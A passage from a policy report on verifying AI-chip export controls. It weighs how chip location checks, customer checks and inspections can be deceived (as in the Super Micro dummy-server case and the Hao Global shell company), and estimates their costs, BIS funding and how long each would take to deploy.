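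### Keys, firmware, connections and silence

If someone copies a chip's secret key, another computer can answer as if it were that chip. The verifier can't detect this from the signature, which is genuine. The main defence is to store the key where the owner can't read it and to do all the signing inside the chip. Giving every chip a different key limits the damage from each theft. A verifier might later notice the same key being used in two places, or ask the owner to produce the chip.

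A firmware flaw can be more serious because every chip with that firmware has it. Signed firmware and rollback protection keep out other versions, but they don't help if the current one is faulty. The manufacturer then has to issue a fix and persuade owners to install it. The verifier could enforce this by setting a deadline, after which it rejects replies from chips whose attestation shows the faulty version.

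The chip and the verifier communicate through equipment that the chip's owner controls. The owner can delay messages, forward them elsewhere or try to change them, but the signed and timed exchange limits what he can gain. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could also overload the landmark servers with traffic or interfere with their clocks, which would make the measured times wrong for every chip those servers check. They recommend using many well-protected landmarks and repeating the measurements.

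The easiest way to avoid a location check is to unplug the chip, which takes no skill, so the defence has to come from the verifier's rules. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when measurements can't rule out a restricted country, the regulator could assume the chip is in one. That would be hard on an honest owner with a poor connection or a broken server. It seems fairer to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate, and to give the owner a deadline to explain it.

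Investigators could still have too many cases. If 1% of 100,000 chips stopped responding in a month for ordinary reasons, investigators would have 1,000 chips to look into. A smuggler's 50 chips might remain unresolved for a long time, especially if the smuggler had a believable story about repairs.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior executive and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in sales at the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

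According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records naming it as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

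The buyer still had to show that it had the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in places where the buyer claimed to be storing the real ones. Some were in a rented warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a later Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, including attaching serial-number stickers.

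The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates these preparations to December 2025 and reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* stated in mid-November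 that the allegations had not been established in court. That was too broad because Sun had already admitted his part, but his plea does not prove the case against Liaw and Chang.

The alleged scheme took money, space and helpers, but nobody had to break into a chip. A dummy server can pass a box count or a label check, but it can't sign a random number. An inspector who picked ten servers and had them switched on would probably have exposed the fraud. The claim that the servers were in storage gave the buyer an excuse for not running them. BIS could remove that excuse by requiring owners of stored servers to power up a few on request, at the site or in a nearby data center.

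The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. A seller has good reason to investigate a customer of that size, but also a lot to lose by finding something wrong.

### Why the inspector should choose the sample

An inspector does not have to test every chip, as long as the owner can't predict which ones he will choose. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks for *n* at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is roughly

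$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 300 of the 2,000 chips at a data center in Johor had gone to China, an inspector who asked to see 20 chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.85<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.96). If only ten chips were missing, the chance would fall to about 10%. A small random sample will therefore probably detect large-scale diversion but miss the loss of a few chips.

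The calculation assumes that the owner can't pass off something else as a missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose having owners send in randomly chosen chips, but here too an owner could put the requested serial number on another chip or send a replica. They would have owners use an established carrier such as FedEx, which makes it harder to send a chip secretly from another country.

Video inspections have a newer weakness. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could replace the live video of a data center with a fake generated in real time. They propose using cameras that prove their identity with a built-in key and placing each camera in view of another so that tampering is visible. An on-site inspector avoids this problem but still has to check whether the machines are real.

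### False papers and genuine shell companies

Forging documents is cheap and takes little technical skill. Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing chips through export papers "low" for effectiveness, partly for this reason. Checking a company register can expose a crude forgery, so a careful evader uses a real company instead.

A Texas case shows how little such a company needs. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling charges over a scheme to export H100s and H200s. The company was founded in 2014 but was inactive until October 2024, and operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Over the next seven months, it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached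 China.

A rule that flagged only newly registered companies would have missed Hao Global, which was ten years old on paper. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that controlled products could not leave the country without licences. A visit to the office would have been more informative than the registration date or the signature.

Hao Global's finances were another clue. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes a US attorney who described it as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with ties to China funded the scheme. The supplier may have seen only payments from a Texas company, whereas the company's bank could see where the money came from. Suppliers could narrow this gap by asking customers where their funds come from.

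Nominee owners are harder to detect. A nominee holds shares or a directorship on behalf of someone who stays hidden. His passport is genuine and the company register correctly lists his name, so a provider that only verifies documents will find nothing wrong. It might learn more by asking how he paid for his shares and who makes the company's decisions, though a nominee can prepare answers in advance.

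### Complicit staff

An employee who wants a sale to go through can mislead the seller's own reviewers. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that prosecutors there have charged a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and seven others over the resale of Super Micro servers to China. In September 2025, Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to check the site where the buyer said it would install 130 servers. The manager allegedly knew that the buyer was presenting a price quotation as a lease and that the space could not support that many machines. Prosecutors say he hid this from Nvidia's reviewers and urged the company to speed up the deal before the review was finished.

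The allegations are still before the court, and a project manager at the company that provided the space denies wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, the site visit failed because the reviewers relied on a colleague for the facts they had come to check. Customs officers, who had no stake in the sale, later stopped the last 56 servers from leaving for Japan without an export licence. False information in the licence application exposed the scheme.

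Cloud providers could face the same problem with their salespeople. Having another employee approve large customers would help, particularly if that employee's pay did not depend on sales. An outside auditor is better placed to catch collusion among several employees, but can also be a target. US prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing parent, with helping to recruit people to inspect mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

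### How often do fronts get past banks?

Banks have checked customers for decades, so their record should be a guide to what cloud providers could expect. In November 2026, a Brooklyn jury found Huawei guilty of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, among other crimes (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal. The verdict suggests that a large customer can mislead its banks despite their experience and legal duties. In the Texas case, too, tens of millions of dollars reached a company with hardly any assets.

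Neither case gives a failure rate, and court cases can't provide one because they leave out the fronts that banks turned away and those that nobody discovered. A better test would be to send applications from invented companies to many banks or cloud providers and count how many pass. Until someone does this for large rentals of AI chips, any percentage for the reliability of customer checks would be a guess.

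### What one success opens

| Deception | What the evader needs | What one success opens | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a chip's key | Physical access, equipment and rare skill | One chip's identity, if every chip has its own key | The chip answers from two places, or the owner can't produce it |
| Using a firmware flaw | Rare skill and time to find it | Potentially every chip with that firmware | The manufacturer or outside researchers find the flaw |
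| Interfering with a landmark | A break-in or an insider | Every chip that relies on that landmark | Other landmarks give conflicting results |
| Disconnecting chips | Control of the site | Any number of chips | Missing replies, if someone expects them |
| Showing dummy servers | Money, storage space and helpers | Every server that the inspector counts as present | Someone tries to run them, or a helper talks |
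| Using a front company | Registration, money and perhaps a nominee | One account or buyer, which may be very large | Payment records, an audit or a tip |
| Recruiting an employee | A bribe or a shared interest in the sale | Every order that the employee can influence | A second reviewer or an outside agency looks at the order |

The cost of deceiving a hardware check depends heavily on whether the evader has to repeat the attack. If copying one key cost $20,000, doing it for 1,000 chips would cost $20 million. A firmware flaw, once found, could compromise all 1,000 chips, and the finder could sell it to others. Limits on the links between groups of chips have a similar weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an evader might connect separate groups by compromising only a small number of devices.

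A front company normally has to pass each provider's checks separately, so one false identity doesn't give access to every cloud provider. But the people behind it can reuse the same method under a new name, and one account can be worth billions of dollars. Providers can limit their losses by starting unfamiliar customers with small orders and repeating the checks as the orders grow.

Keeping up a deception is often harder than starting one. If someone faking the location of a smuggled chip has a 5% chance of being exposed at each monthly check, and the checks are independent, they have about a 16% chance of going undetected for three years (0.95<sup>36</sup> ≈ 0.16). In practice their chances may be better, since a trick that passes one check will often pass the next. But each new landmark, firmware update or visit gives the verifier another chance to expose the deception.

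A tenant with a false identity may need to keep it up only until the work is finished. At the same 5% monthly risk of discovery, a front company renting chips for 90 days would have an 86% chance of going undetected. The provider can cut off the tenant's access as soon as it discovers the deception, whereas nobody can cut off access to an ordinary smuggled chip. But the provider can't take back a model that the tenant has already trained and downloaded.

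## What does each cost, and how soon could it work?

Customer checks and inspections can start almost immediately, and their main cost is staff time. Software location checks could probably start within a year and might cost only a few dollars per chip if enough data centers share the landmark servers. Firmware licensing might take about as long to develop, but enclosures and new silicon would take years. Published cost figures are scarce and sometimes inconsistent.

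### Maturity and effectiveness

Besides "established" mechanisms, Avellar and Grunewald list "relatively established" ones, which would adapt an existing method, and "novel" ones, which nobody uses for verification yet.

| Mechanism | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
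| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Video inspections with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Comparing stated use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
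| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Audits of computing power provided | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

They did not rate cost separately, but judged it qualitatively when choosing which mechanisms to include. They also set a one-year limit, so even the "novel" mechanisms in the table are ones they think could be running fairly soon.

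That limit is probably also why on-chip licensing, enclosures and new silicon are missing, since all three would be novel by the same definitions. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires customers to buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. It shows that licensing can work for charging customers, but keeping a chip from a smuggler is much harder.

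The "high" rating for delay-based checks seems generous, because Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe ways a sophisticated actor could evade them. Brass and Aarne's IAPS report also warns that moderately advanced adversaries could manipulate delay-based methods. The rating is easier to defend when the only aim is to use a nearby landmark to show that a chip is not in China.

### What landmark servers cost

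Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million, and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network range matches an estimate that Transformer attributes to IAPS, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

Avellar and Grunewald cite Brass and Aarne for these costs, but the 2024 report's summary gives a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. Part of the difference is that Brass and Aarne thought several dozen servers would be enough. But even 36 servers at $25,000 each would cost $900,000 a year, so Brass and Aarne must also have assumed cheaper servers.

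Either range could be right, depending on whether the landmarks have to resist a hostile government. Brass and Aarne note that an off-the-shelf server could run the software. A landmark that has to resist a hostile government also needs a locked rack, hardened software and a direct connection to the data center's network. The higher range is safer for budgeting, and it is still small for a company like Nvidia.

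### The cost for 750 chips

A data center with 750 H100s is just below the size at which the November rule could require a licence to rent all of them to a Chinese company. If the chips each rent for $2 an hour, as in the earlier example, and are always busy, the site earns $36,000 a day, or about $13.1 million a year.

Chips share the landmark servers, so the cost per chip depends on how many chips use them. If a million chips share a network that costs $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, each chip's share is $2.50 to $12.50 a year, and the 750-chip site's share is about $1,900 to $9,400 a year. If only 100,000 chips use the network, about the number Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers, the cost per chip is ten times as high.

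Following up on missing replies could cost more than the servers. Suppose 1% of the site's chips fail to answer each month for ordinary reasons, and each case takes an official four hours to resolve. That comes to 90 cases and 360 hours a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects the extra BIS staff under the Chip Security Act to cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or about $120 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate the follow-up costs $43,200 a year, or $58 per chip. The cost might be much lower, because one network fault can stop many chips from replying at once, and an official would need to investigate that fault only once.

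The cost of customer verification depends more on the number of tenants than on the number of chips. If a full check takes 80 hours at the same rate, it costs $9,600, or about $13 per chip when one company rents the whole site. If fifty companies rent 15 chips each and all get the full check, the total rises to $480,000, or $640 per chip. These figures support Egan and Heim's proposal to reserve the full check for large customers.

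Refusing a customer can cost much more than checking one. If the provider turns a tenant away and the site sits empty for a month, the provider loses about $1.1 million in rent. Cost estimates that count only compliance staff omit this loss, though it is probably what worries a neocloud most.

An inspection also costs mostly staff time. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department wants nearly $152 million for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, or about $486,000 per post. This is about twice the budget office's figure, perhaps because new agents need equipment and training as well as pay. If a visit takes two agents a week each, including travel and the report, it costs about $20,000, or $27 per chip.

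Random return requests would avoid the travel. Avellar and Grunewald expect them to add little to the normal work of swapping faulty chips, citing a US computing center that replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the 750-chip site would replace three or four chips a year, so three return requests would nearly double the work. Those three requests would have only about a 39% chance of exposing an owner who had sent 15% of the chips abroad. BIS would need to request more chips to detect that reliably, and the added work would no longer be so small.

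Licensing and tamper protection are harder to price. The firmware might cost about as much to develop as the firmware for location checks, but running a licensing authority would cost extra. If a licence failed by mistake, the site would lose $36,000 for each day its chips were idle, which is several times the highest estimate of what it would pay towards the landmark network in a year.

Nobody appears to sell a tamper-responding enclosure for AI chips, so there is no market price. If one added $1,000 per chip, the site would pay $750,000, or about three weeks' rent. With new silicon, the designer pays for the engineering and can spread the cost over the whole production run. Every $10 million spent on design and testing adds $10 per chip in a run of a million.

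| Approach | Main assumption | Cost per chip | Cost for 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | A million chips share them | $2.50–$12.50 a year | $1,900–$9,400 a year |
| Following up missing replies | 1% of chips a month, four hours each | $58 a year | $43,200 a year |
| Customer verification | One tenant, 80 hours | $13 per check | $9,600 per check |
| Inspection | Two agents for a week | $27 per visit | $20,000 per visit |
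| Licensing by firmware | One day of mistaken shutdown | $48 | $36,000 |
| Enclosure | $1,000 per chip | $1,000 | $750,000 |
| New silicon | $10 million of design work, a million chips | $10 | $7,500 |

These estimates are illustrative, because most of the assumptions have no published source. They suggest that location checks, one customer check and one inspection a year would be affordable together. Even at the top of the range, the combined cost is about $82,000, or 0.6% of the site's annual rent.

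### Can BIS afford the inspectors?

BIS requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, nearly twice its $235 million budget for fiscal 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Under the request, BIS would have 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. These include 38 more engineers to decide which products need licences and give technical evidence in criminal cases.

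Most of the increase is for enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the enforcement unit's funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65.

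If the 25 officials abroad only inspected data centers, and each visit took two of them a week, they could make about 600 visits in a 48-week year. But they also handle other controlled goods. If they spent a tenth of their time on AI chips, they could make about 60 visits, or about 156 with the larger staff. That would be enough for the largest sites and some suspicious ones, but probably too few to routinely inspect every foreign data center.

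BIS might also struggle to hire so quickly. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS gained 182 funded positions between fiscal 2013 and 2024, growing from 403 to 585. The new request would add 370 in the enforcement unit alone. The GAO recommended that the Commerce Department plan its workforce over the long term, and the department agreed.

Congress may not provide the full amount. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $158 million for the defense-related part of export enforcement, more than the $122 million Kessler reports for the whole unit that year. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* supports an increase.

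Fines might cover the cost of BIS's enforcement in a good year, but they are an unreliable way to pay for checks on AI chips, especially if the checks deter smugglers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, but most of the money can come from a few large cases, such as a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to bring in less than $500,000 in extra revenue by 2036.

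Holland & Knight reports that the November rule abolished the validated end user programme for data centers, so inspectors may no longer be able to start from its inventory logs. BIS could require similar records as a condition of export licences, which would save inspectors time.

### Lead times

Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if inspectors have access to the data centers. Most of the other methods they studied, including many intended for a treaty between rival governments, would need years of research first.

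Customer verification needs no new technology, so its timing depends mostly on the law. National Law Review reports that BIS released the November rule on the 16th, three days before it took effect. The rule gives providers 90 days to bring existing services into compliance, which they could do with hurried checks. The stalled 2024 proposal would have allowed a year to set up a proper programme.

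Estimates of how soon location checks could work depend on whether the chips need new hardware. Transformer reports that some critics argue the schedule proposed in the Chip Security Act was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. If a firmware update is enough, a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer.

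Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be "that much work" for Nvidia. His view is informed, but it comes from outside Nvidia, and writing firmware is only part of the job. O'Gara and colleagues list scaling location checks to millions of chips as an open research question. A year seems a more cautious estimate than six months for a system that must work across many companies' networks.

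Licensing by firmware might also take about a year in Petrie's best case, though it would need more testing than firmware that only answers pings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an add-on secure processor would take less than two years to design and test, and manufacturing and installation would take more time. O'Gara and colleagues expect that approaches requiring major changes to the AI chip would take several years to reach production.

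### How quickly a new feature spreads

A feature that appears only on new chips covers more of the world's computing power as new chips outnumber old ones. If the total grows *g*-fold in a year, chips shipped since the start of the year make up this share at the end:

$$1 - \frac{1}{g}$$

Li's estimate that the total grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026 gives

$$1 - \frac{1}{2.6} \approx 62\%.$$

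After two years at the same rate, the share would be 1 − 1/2.6<sup>2</sup>, or about 85%.

These figures assume that growth is steady, no chips are retired, and every designer puts the feature in every new chip from the first day. If only Nvidia adopted the feature and kept its 62.5% share of new computing power, coverage after one year would be about 38% instead of 62%. The formula measures coverage as a share of computing power, so the share of chips covered would be lower if newer chips are more powerful.

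Development time delays when a feature starts shipping. Three years after a decision, a feature that took one year to develop would have been shipping for two years, while one that took three years would just be starting to ship.

| Approach | Lead time | Share of computing power three years after the decision, counting new chips only |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by firmware | Six months to a year | 85–91% |
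| Licensing by firmware | About a year at best | 85% |
| Add-on processor and enclosure | Perhaps two years, including production | 62% |
| New silicon | Two to three years, possibly longer | 0–62% |

Firmware can achieve higher coverage than this because owners can install it on chips they already have. If the owners of half the older computing power installed the update, coverage one year after its release would be 1 − 0.5/2.6, or about 81%. The uncovered share would probably include most of the chips that smugglers hold.

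Customer verification and inspections do not depend on the age of the chip. If a neocloud in Johor has 500 old H100s and 250 new Blackwells, it can identify the tenants of all 750 on the day a rule takes effect. An inspector can check both kinds on the same visit.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that the longer a hardware feature takes to arrive, the more chips will lack it. The world had very roughly 32 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026. If that total grows 2.6-fold again over the next 12 months, it will increase by about 51 million, an average of more than 4 million a month. Chips added during a delay would lack the feature unless they could be updated later.
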